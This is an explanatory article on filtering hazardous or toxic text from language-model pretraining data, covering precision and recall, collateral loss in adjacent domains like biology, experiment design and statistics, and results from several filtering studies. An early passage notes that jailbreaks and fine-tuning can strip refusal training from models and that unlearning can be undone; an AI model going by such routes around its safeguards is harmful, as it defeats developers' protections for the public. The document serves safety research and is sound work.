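# What language models lose when hazardous or toxic text is filtered from their pretraining data

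## What filtering removes and what it can cost

Data filtering is the removal of selected text from a language model's training corpus before training begins. Developers routinely filter for quality by removing duplicates, spam and garbled pages. They use much the same methods to filter for safety, but the text they remove may be accurate and well written. They remove it because a model trained on it could help someone build a weapon, break into a computer system or abuse another person. Such text is rarely separate from useful text. Papers on how a virus passes between mammals interest vaccine researchers as well as would-be attackers, and a filter that looks for slurs may remove a post that quotes a slur to complain about it.

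Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the larger stage, the model processes a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal weights. The model learns grammar, chemistry, legal phrasing and insults all in this way. It can then continue text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers make it usable through post-training, in which they train it further on sample conversations and reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, while post-training needs far less computing and a great deal of human labour.

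Much safety work happens in post-training. A developer collects dangerous requests and trains the model to decline them, so that it will not explain how to culture a pathogen, but the facts about pathogens stay in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports the view that safety training is a suppressive "wrapper" on top of existing capabilities. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning are two common ways to get past it. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around the refusal. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a fairly small set of new examples, can remove the refusal altogether, and the review warns that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks may do this by accident. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Researchers have also tried "unlearning",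 which aims to erase knowledge after pretraining, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) points out that further training can rapidly undo that too.

Filtering the training data is appealing because a later user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, rates data filtering as the hardest of the currently available safeguards to undo once a model is public. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user pastes into the prompt or that a search tool fetches.

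### One document's path through a filter

A pretraining corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so a filter has to be automatic and use little compute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with the usual parts for text related to biological weapons. A program first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them, without further checks. This step keeps more than nine in ten documents. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on labelled examples of weapons-related papers, ordinary biology and general text. The classifier gives each chunk of a document a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the chunk is to be the kind of text the filter targets. If any chunk scores above a threshold that the developer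 set in advance, the filter removes the whole document.

The filter used by O'Brien and colleagues removed some harmless documents, including the Wikipedia article on the 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament. The article explains how the organisers seeded the teams and which of them had a bye to the quarterfinals, and it mentions that the event ended after one day because of COVID-19. O'Brien and colleagues found it in a small random sample of removed documents, along with a news item on oil prices during the Omicron wave and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. They name discussion of the pandemic as a common source of such mistakes, which would explain the removal of the basketball article and the oil news, but the programming question is harder to explain. They deliberately preferred losing harmless pages to missing hazardous ones, and their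 threshold was accordingly very low, at 0.0105.

Filters can also make the opposite mistake and leave hazardous text in the corpus. A document can slip past a word list because it uses everyday language, or past a classifier because it differs from the classifier's training examples. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained almost entirely on scientific papers would miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms to make the training examples more varied. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) raises the possibility that models that learn efficiently from small amounts of data could learn from the very few hazardous documents a filter misses.

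### Counting the mistakes

The target domain, often called the forget domain in papers, is the knowledge that a developer wants to keep out of the model. The adjacent domain is benign knowledge that shares vocabulary and concepts with the target domain. For example, general biology is adjacent to bioweapons, and network administration is adjacent to hacking.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 20 are hazardous, 80 are ordinary biology and 900 are about everything else. A filter removes 50 of the 1,000, as follows.

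| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous (target domain) | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ordinary biology (adjacent domain) | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Everything else | 8 | 892 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of the target text that the filter removed, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of the removed text that belonged to the target, here 18 out of 50, or 36%, so the other 64% of the removed text was harmless.

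The filter removed 32 of the 980 benign documents, about 3%, but 24 of those were about biology, the domain adjacent to the hazardous text. Biology lost 30% of its documents and everything else lost less than 1%, so a broad test of general knowledge could easily miss a loss that a biology exam would show. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide to the harm, because this filter sorted 966 of the 1,000 documents correctly, while one that removed nothing would have scored 980.

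Lowering the threshold removes more text. If the filter removes 100 documents, it might catch all 20 hazardous ones, for a recall of 100%, but precision drops to 20% because the other 80 documents are harmless. A higher threshold might remove only 15 documents, 12 of them hazardous. Precision is then 80%, but eight hazardous documents stay. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a better classifier. At the proportions in the table, filtering a corpus of 400 million documents would leave 800,000 hazardous documents in and take 12.8 million harmless ones out.

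Real filters can be about this lopsided. The word list of O'Brien and colleagues, used alone, had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a test set that mixed scientific papers with web pages. They did not measure either on the training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been a very large job, but they think their filters clearly remove a lot wrongly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a filter's failure may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean training the model again from scratch.

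### What the model can lose

Precision and recall count the removal of any document labeled hazardous as a success, even if the document also has legitimate uses. Much of the knowledge in a target domain is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen. A few of the 18 hazardous documents counted as successes in the table above would have been useful to some vaccine researcher. Better classifiers should reduce the loss caused by the filter's mistakes, but even a perfect classifier would remove useful knowledge that falls within the developer's chosen target. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

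Collateral loss is the drop in benign ability that filtering causes. Researchers measure it by comparing the filtered model with a matched model trained without the filter, and the obvious place to look is in subjects close to the filtered material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested harmless chemistry and biology separately because an overly aggressive filter was most likely to do damage there. A loss in these subjects may matter most to a student or a doctor, even if the model does well at everything else.

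Filtering could reduce a model's general ability, such as following a passage, reasoning about everyday situations or writing code, even when it doesn't target those subjects. It leaves the developer with less text, so some documents have to be repeated or new ones found. It also changes the mix of documents. Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed in the final phase of pretraining were scientific papers, and removing papers leaves less of every kind of dense technical prose. Their classifier also removed translation exercises, including an English and French passage about monitoring droughts, and they suspect this is because it was trained only on English. They caution that removing so much text may change a model's behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect.

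Filtering may also make a model worse at recognising the kind of text that was removed, or make it harder for a developer to control how the model handles that text. A model that moderates a forum has to identify threats, and an assistant has to notice that a question is about nerve agents before it can decline to answer. Rathi and Radford describe the concern that a model might need to "know" the undesired material to respond to it properly, for example by refusing. Unlike a weaker grasp of biology, this loss would affect safety directly, because removing the text may make later refusal training less effective.

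Most large developers report some safety filtering but publish little about its effects. Casper and colleagues find that model cards, the documents that accompany a release, often omit even how much text the filter removed.

### Knowledge and manner

A filter can target the information in a text, such as instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, which are hazardous whatever their tone. It can also target an objectionable tone, as in abusive language, which may contain no facts.

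O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for "propensities", which include toxicity and attempted compliance with harmful requests. A model gets precise scientific knowledge from a small part of the corpus. If the developer removes that part, the model has little from which to reconstruct, say, the mutation that lets a virus travel through the air. An insult requires no rare fact, so a model that has learned ordinary English from novels, arguments and news reports already has most of what it needs to produce one, even if the developer has removed every page that a classifier scored as toxic. O'Brien and colleagues proposed the hypothesis to explain why studies of science filters and studies of toxicity filters had reached conclusions that seemed to conflict.

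Later reviews repeat the distinction, but they are not fully independent support because Casper and O'Brien also lead one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a slightly different distinction, that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Niche scientific topics are knowledge but also narrow, and Casper and colleagues group them with toxicity among the cases where filtering has not produced a durable safeguard. A developer would therefore want to consider how broad the target is as well as whether it consists of facts.

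The likely side effects differ as well. The harmless text lost to a filter for hazardous science comes mainly from neighbouring sciences. A filter for abusive language may instead leave the model less able to recognise abuse, and may make it harder for later training to steer the model away from producing it. Evidence that one kind of filter does little harm to a model is therefore weak evidence about the other.

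## Designing a comparison that can detect the loss

A careless comparison can easily miss a collateral loss of three or four points on a biology exam. Before training, a developer has to decide what to compare the filtered model with and how small a loss the comparison should be able to detect.

### A matched pair of models

The basic experiment is to train two models from scratch with the same design, settings and number of tokens, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. Comparing the filtered model with an earlier model, or with another company's model of the same size, would mix the filter's effect with every other difference between the two.

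The filtered and unfiltered models have to train on the same number of tokens, because a model that trains on less text usually ends up worse at everything. If a filter removes 8% of the corpus and the developer trains only on the rest, part of any drop in performance comes from the shorter training. Chen and colleagues kept the number of examples equal, which also keeps the token counts equal if every example has the same length, but not if each example is a whole document, because scientific papers are longer than most web pages.

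The two models should also share a random seed, the number from which the training program generates the starting weights and the order of the documents, because different seeds produce slightly different models even from identical data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared models of 3 billion parameters with and without a short first stage of training on artificial sequences, using three seeds for each. The average score of the models without this stage varied by 0.5 points between seeds, but the gain from adding it, measured within each seed, varied by only 0.2 points (1.9, 1.9 and 1.7). On one grammar test, however, the change within each seed still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Filtering prevents the order of documents from matching exactly, but the developer can leave each surviving document in its original place and put the replacements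 in the gaps.

Matched pairs are expensive to train. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days on 128 high-end chips for each model of 6.9 billion parameters, and their compute contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000, so many researchers can afford only one pair. Glarou and Jaggi, who worked with models of up to about 1 billion parameters, list their use of a single seed as a limitation.

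### What to put in the gap

To keep the token counts equal, researchers have to replace the removed text. The simplest way is to repeat text that passed the filter. O'Brien and colleagues did this in the main phase of pretraining, where their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents and the filtered model trained on the rest slightly more than once. Repetition needs no new data, but it gives the filtered model less variety. Chen and colleagues instead started from a larger pool so that enough text remained after filtering, which isn't possible for a developer who already trains on all the good text available.

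The third option is benign text from the same field. In the final phase of training, which was richer in science, O'Brien and colleagues filled gaps with documents that their word list had flagged but their classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. Kyle O'Brien later said that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology offset most of the loss in benign knowledge, but he gave no figures. The team released no two models that differ only in the replacement text, so it is hard to say how much the extra biology contributed.

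The choice of replacement text changes what the experiment measures. If extra biology text replaces what was filtered out, the comparison measures the combined effect of the filter and a remedy, so a small loss does not show that the filter alone would have caused little loss. The extra biology might have improved the unfiltered model too. Training a third model with the filter, but with ordinary web text as the replacement, would separate the two effects. A developer who can train only one pair of models should use the replacement planned for the full-scale run, because that comparison measures the loss users will experience.

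### Tests at three distances from the target

The filtered model needs tests in the target domain, the adjacent domain and subjects unrelated to either. The target tests check whether the filter worked, because a filter that removed nothing relevant would also show no collateral loss. For these tests, many studies use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They often test benign knowledge with MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.

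| | Target | Adjacent | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP biology | MMLU high-school and college biology | 53 other MMLU subjects, everyday reasoning, reading |
| Chen and colleagues | WMDP | MMLU chemistry and biology | Prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical articles and exams | Biology papers, MMLU biology | Papers outside medicine, other MMLU subjects |

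The loss researchers find depends partly on which subjects they count as benign. O'Brien and colleagues left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of both benign groups because they overlap with WMDP. This keeps the overlapping questions from affecting the benign scores, but it also means neither score can show a loss in ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, counted virology as part of the target. A developer whose users include virologists would want a separate virology test.

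A broad average cannot replace the adjacent tests. MMLU has 14,042 questions, of which 310 cover high-school biology and 144 cover college biology. If accuracy on those 454 questions fell by 10 points and nothing else changed, the overall score would fall by only 0.3 points, which could not be told apart from the ordinary variation between training runs. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their seed, and the MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 0.57 points.

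### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Raw accuracy therefore makes losses look smaller than they are, and Chen and colleagues subtract the guessing score first:

share of ability kept = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

Their filter lowered accuracy on WMDP by only 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. But chance is 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filter therefore removed 33% of the measurable ability, which is the figure they report.

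Both accuracies have an error of ±0.4 points, which is 6.9% of 5.8 and 4.6% of 8.7. If the errors are independent, the relative error in the ratio is √(6.9² + 4.6²) = 8.3%. The cut is then 33% ± 5.5 percentage points. If ±0.4 is a standard error, the 95% range is about 22% to 44%, so there is little doubt that the filter had an effect, but the size of that effect is quite uncertain.

Chen and colleagues do not say what the ±0.4 measures. It probably leaves out the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. At an accuracy of 33.7%, that variation alone gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, even with all of WMDP's roughly 3,700 questions. Using 0.8 instead of 0.4 widens the range to 12–55%, although comparing the models question by question would narrow it.

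The formula also shows why the unfiltered model must score well above chance. If it scores 26% where guessing would score 25%, it has only one point to lose, and an error of 0.4 points in each score is too large to measure that loss reliably. The 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues scored 25.9% on MMLU after training on 210 billion tokens, so a filter could have removed every page of biology without measurably lowering the score. Rathi and Radford tried exam questions on models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters and found even the unfiltered ones too weak to give any signal. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by training their unfiltered model until it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, with extra science text in the last phase to help it get there.

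For prose and code, Chen and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is lower for better models. Their score is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a 5% rise in perplexity gives 0.95. On a multiple-choice test, a score of 0.95 means that the model lost a twentieth of its ability above chance. The two scores aren't comparable, because perplexity has no chance level to subtract.

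### How small a drop the test can show

Suppose the unfiltered model answers half of MMLU's 454 biology questions correctly. The standard error, which is the typical gap between this score and the score on an endless supply of similar questions, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 454), or 2.3 points. The difference between two models' scores combines both models' errors, so its standard error is 3.3 points. A measured drop has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 6.5 points, to count as significant at the usual 5% level. A true drop of 6.5 points would pass that test only half the time. To be detected in four experiments out of five, a true drop has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 9.3 points. A comparison with one run of each model could therefore easily miss a fall from 50% to 45%.

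Paired scoring helps at no extra cost. The developer compares the two models question by question, so that a hard question lowers both scores and cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the paired difference as

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually about as large as the error of one model alone. In the biology example this is 2.3 points, and the smallest reliably detectable drop falls to 6.6 points. Two models that share 95% of their training text should agree more often than Wang's pairs, so the real limit may be lower. Counting the disagreements in a small trial would tell.

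The developer can also record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference this way takes about 969 questions, assuming probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Miller mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, but these assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. The table uses the corrected figure.

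| Scoring method | Standard error, 454 questions | Drop found four times in five | Questions needed to find a 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accuracies | 3.3 points | 9.3 points | 4,360 |
| Paired accuracies, Wang's rule | 2.3 points | 6.6 points | 2,180 |
| Paired probabilities, correlation 0.5 | 1.4 points | 3.8 points | 730 |
| Paired probabilities, correlation 0.8 | 0.9 points | 2.4 points | 290 |

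The last two rows make small models look better than they are, because these models' probabilities bunch together near the guessing level. When Madaan and colleagues scored their models on a version of MMLU that hides the options, accuracy was 12.5 points above chance but the average probability was only 2 points above it. They report that probability has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than accuracy on every benchmark where they compared the two, but they count the guessing score as signal. After subtracting that score, probability keeps its advantage on some tests, such as the ARC-Challenge science questions, but loses it on this version of MMLU, where the ratio is about 100 for accuracy and 50 for probability. It seems safest to compute both accuracy and probability.

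More questions help only if they are independent. A model's answers to ten questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error on one reading test. A developer who writes extra biology questions should therefore draw them from many sources.

### Luck in the training run

A second run with a new seed would give a somewhat different model, which adds to the noise from question sampling. Madaan and colleagues found standard deviations between seeds of 0.41 points on a test with 1,838 questions, 0.80 on one with 1,165 and 2.15 on one with 100, generally well below the error from question sampling. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite for fine-tuning, where the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. Madaan and colleagues pretrained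 from scratch and kept the documents in a fixed order, while the fine-tuning runs also shuffled theirs. A comparison of filtered and unfiltered pretraining is closer to Madaan and colleagues' setup, but it changes the documents as well as the starting point, so their figures are probably a minimum.

Training three pairs with three seeds and averaging the three differences divides the training noise by about 1.7. It doesn't reduce the question noise, because all three pairs are tested on the same questions. If extra pairs are too expensive, a developer can use checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters with different starting weights or data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a run also varied a lot between seeds. On ARC-Challenge,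 scores from the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter runs covered a range of 1.7 points. Averaging scores over several late checkpoints made predictions of large models' performance from small models consistently more reliable, and it requires only some extra testing.

A model's average score over many tests varies less between training runs than its score on a single test. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of one model's training on three separate sets of data. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the score on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. So if one test out of ten falls by a point after filtering, the filter may not be the cause.

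Showing that there is no loss is harder than showing that there is one. Suppose the filtered model scores one point lower, with a standard error of 2.3. The drop is not significant, but a true loss of 5 points would fit the same data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalence test, which suits this problem. The researcher states the largest acceptable difference in advance, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The paper also compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference chance alone produces. Such checks are useful because standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, according to a 2026 finding by Messing that the paper cites. The true errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

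### Turning prediction loss into compute

Prediction loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token, and lower is better. A developer can measure it on ordinary biology papers without writing any questions, and every token provides a measurement. Heineman and colleagues found measures of this kind more reliable than accuracy for comparing training choices. A rise in loss from 2.00 to 2.01 means little to most people, so researchers convert the loss into effective compute, which is the training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss.

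Rathi and Radford train a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and plot prediction loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, which means that prediction loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is the slope. They then read off the compute at which this line reaches the filtered model's prediction loss. In symbols,

compute ratio = (filtered prediction loss / unfiltered prediction loss)^(1/α)

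Assume, for illustration, that α = 0.05. If filtering raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.01, or 0.5%, the developer would need about 10% more compute to get back to the original prediction loss (1.005^20 ≈ 1.10), provided that the filtered model improves with scale at the same rate. On a large training run this is a serious expense. The result depends heavily on the exponent, and with α = 0.1 the same rise would require only about 5% more compute. The calculation also magnifies noise, so at α = 0.05 a random 0.1% difference in loss between two runs looks like a 2% difference in compute.

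The formula leaves out the fact that no model can predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that the preceding words do not determine. A fuller formula adds a constant for this irreducible loss:

prediction loss = E + k × C^(−α)

Suppose E is 1.5, again an assumption. Only 0.5 of the original 2.00 is then reducible, and a rise of 0.01 is 2% of that part. A curve with a constant term needs a larger exponent to fit the same measurements. Matching the original slope at this point requires α = 0.2, so offsetting the rise takes 1.02^5, or about 1.10, times the compute, the same 10% increase as before. Keeping the exponent at 0.05 would wrongly put the increase at 49%.

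The irreducible loss therefore hardly matters for small rises near the researchers' models, but it does matter for large ones. If prediction loss rises from 2 to 3, the simple formula gives a factor of about 3,300 and the fuller one about 240. Collateral losses are usually small enough to avoid this problem, but losses in the target domain may not be. The largest model that Rathi and Radford trained used roughly 900 times the compute of the smallest, if training text grew in proportion to model size. Their headline figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, therefore seems to come from extending the line beyond the models they trained.

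The developer also has to calculate effective compute separately for each kind of text, since a filter may reduce it by 10% on biology papers and not at all on novels. A model trained on fewer papers may have a higher prediction loss on them only because it is worse at predicting how scientists phrase things, so the developer still needs to test factual recall with questions that have right and wrong answers.

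### Flaws in multiple-choice tests

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, while random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. The researchers removed those 405 and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

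A model that has lost facts can still use such shortcuts to answer correctly, which hides part of the loss. But the shortcuts also require some knowledge. After the stricter filter, accuracy fell by 24 points on the 405 shortcut questions and by 8.5 points on the rest. Using the shortcuts must depend partly on recognising which options sound like plausible biology, and a filtered model is worse at that. In both groups of questions, the filter removed about half of the accuracy above the 25% expected from chance. A developer could find a better baseline than 25% by giving the models being compared the options without the questions.

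In cloze scoring, the model receives only the question, so it doesn't have to compare options. The program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. Cloze scoring also works earlier in training. In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, models that scored 25.9% on ordinary MMLU scored 37.5% with cloze scoring. Large, fully trained models tend to do better on the ordinary format (78.7% against 60.6% for Llama 3 70B), so cloze scoring is best suited to small experiments. It may exaggerate a filter's effect on knowledge, because a model whose training data rarely included a technical term will assign a low probability to any answer containing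 it.

A filter might also remove exam papers, leaving the model less familiar with the exam format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 more multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points on the robust WMDP questions and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain it. The same check showed that scores on some general tests are unstable. On LAMBADA, a reading test, both models gained 7 to 10 points from the extra training, and the unfiltered model's score before that training was 51.9% in this experiment but 47.1% in the main results.

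Even a flawless exam measures only part of what a model can lose through filtering. MMLU's biology questions are at school and college level, and a model could learn the answers from textbooks that no weapons filter would remove. But a filter for hazardous science also removes some research papers, so part of the loss may appear only when someone asks the model to plan an experiment or find the fault in a protocol. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP tests factual knowledge and not the use of tools or images, and the same is true of the benign exams. Rathi and Radford went beyond exams by having another language model grade written answers to common health questions for relevance, coherence and correctness, with general instructions as a control.

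Tests of harder skills are often short, so noise is again a problem. On a mathematics contest with 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025). Letting each model attempt every task many times and averaging the results removes much of this noise. Wang calculates that on a programming test with 164 tasks, averaging and paired scoring together reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

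## Losses measured when hazardous science is removed

Three groups have trained models with and without hazardous science in the training data and compared what the models could do. Two groups filtered text and found little or no loss outside the target domain, although their tests could have missed fairly large losses in ordinary biology and chemistry. The third group filtered protein sequences, which are much easier to sort than prose, and measured the side effects more precisely.

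### A biology filter in two strengths

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The main phase used 500 billion tokens of web text, or about 410 million documents. The final phase added 50 billion tokens, half of them from the web and most of the rest from scientific papers, practice tasks with answers, and Wikipedia.

The "strong" filter used the word list described earlier without the classifier, so it removed every document with at least two listed terms. These made up 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Two other models were trained on data filtered with the classifier in the main phase.

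| Main phase | Final phase | WMDP biology, robust | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Word list | Word list (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Word list | With classifier (weak) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| With classifier | With classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
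| With classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. PIQA tests knowledge of how to do everyday things with physical objects, and HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would give a score of 50% on PIQA and 25% on HellaSwag, MMLU and WMDP.

Both filters reduced the knowledge they targeted. The strong filter lowered the cloze score to chance and removed 42% of the above-chance accuracy on the robust multiple-choice questions. The weak filter removed 50% of the above-chance accuracy on the multiple-choice questions but left the cloze score slightly higher than the strong filter did.

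The strong filter removed more documents than the weak filter but lowered the WMDP score only slightly further. Averaged over the two WMDP formats, its model scored 29.9% against 30.4% for the weak filter, while its MMLU score was 1.6 points lower. The classifier may not fully explain the weak filter's better MMLU score, because the researchers also replaced the documents that filter removed in the final phase with approved biology documents. They think that using the classifier in the main phase also helps protect general knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. Using it there raised the average of the four general tests by 0.7 points in one comparison and lowered it by 0.5 in the other.

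### What the general tests could detect

O'Brien and colleagues say in their abstract that they observed no degradation in unrelated capabilities, but they report in an appendix that filtering with the word list alone lowered the average score on the general tests by less than one point.

Most of that drop came from MMLU. The two models whose final-phase data was filtered with only the word list each lost about 1.7 points, or 9% of their accuracy above chance. With 14,042 questions, the sampling error of the difference is about 0.4 points. If the variation between seeds that Madaan and colleagues measured also applies here, random variation between the two training runs adds another 0.8 points, and with one run of each model, only a drop of 1.8 points or more would be significant. When the two models are averaged, the drop is just significant, but choosing those two after seeing the scores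 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

If the drop is real, MMLU's four biology-related subjects cannot account for all of it. A fall of 1.7 points means about 240 fewer correct answers. The four subjects have 720 questions in total, so if the unfiltered model answered half of them correctly and the filtered model only guessed, the difference would be 180 answers. O'Brien and colleagues treat the other 53 subjects as unrelated to the filter, but these include anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine, which could account for some of the remaining loss.

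The weak filter's MMLU loss is only 0.1 points in the table, but that figure is less certain than it looks. In the exam-format check described earlier, the gap between the unfiltered and weakly filtered models was 1.0 points before the extra training and 2.0 after it. The weakly filtered model averaged higher than the unfiltered one on the four general tests (57.9 against 56.1), but nearly all of that advantage came from a 7-point lead on LAMBADA, and the lead was only 2.2 points at the start of the exam-format check.

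HellaSwag, with about 10,000 questions, gives firmer evidence. All five models scored within half a point of one another. Ignoring random variation between training runs, a test of that size would detect a drop of 1.4 points (about a twentieth of the accuracy above chance) 80% of the time. Everyday reasoning therefore seems to have survived, though it is one of the abilities least likely to depend on virology papers.

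The evidence is weakest for ordinary biology, where a loss is most likely. O'Brien and colleagues show the score for high-school and college biology only as a bar in a chart, without a number, and their claim of no degradation covers only unrelated abilities. As calculated earlier, comparing one run of each model on these 454 questions can reliably detect only a drop of about 6.6 points or more. If the unfiltered model answered half of them correctly, filtering could have removed nearly a quarter of its above-chance score without a reliably detectable drop.

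The models were also fairly weak. The unfiltered one scored 43% on the robust WMDP questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a commercial open-weight model of similar size, scored 65%. A better-trained model would learn more biology without filtering, so filtering could cause a larger loss.

### Ordinary medicine among the removed documents

O'Brien and colleagues also printed twelve documents that the weak filter had removed from the final phase, two picked at random from each of six sources. Four of them have nothing to do with biology: the basketball article, the oil news, the programming question and the translation exercise. The other eight are about medicine or biology:

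- a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease
- a study of small RNA molecules in the blood cells of hepatitis B patients
- a report on the rejection of transplanted airways in mice
- an encyclopaedia entry on combining antibiotics
- a question about a common error in sequencing single cells
- a popular article on the deadliest viruses
- an answer about protein levels in prostate cancer
- an answer about how to make amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria

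None of the eight sampled documents explains how to make or spread a pathogen. The sample is too small to give an error rate, and it weights minor sources the same as the scientific papers that made up most of the removals. However, both sampled papers were ordinary medicine, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the removed papers as commonly biomedical, public health and virology research. They think most removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were mistakes. The strong and weak filters also disagreed most about StackExchange documents.

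In an experiment added to the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues further trained finished models on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier had scored highest. WMDP scores rose noticeably less than after training on the same number of tokens from the papers behind the benchmark. Those papers had an advantage because the benchmark's questions came from them. Still, the result suggests that even the highest-scoring removed documents contained only a modest amount of the knowledge that WMDP tests.

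Removing documents like these would hardly change a model's scores on school and college exam questions, but someone who asks the model about hepatitis B research might notice the loss.

### Six classifiers for weapons text

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out to remove a broader range of text, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six ways of finding it.

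| Method | How it flags a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text scores the document |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, applies written rules about what is harmful |
| Prediction gap, fine-tuned | A model trained further on weapons text predicts the document much better than the ordinary model does |
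| Prediction gap, prompted | The same comparison, but the specialised model has harmful documents in its prompt instead |
| Word pairs | A very cheap classifier looks at words and pairs of adjacent words |
| Name list | A program measures how densely names from a list of dangerous items occur |

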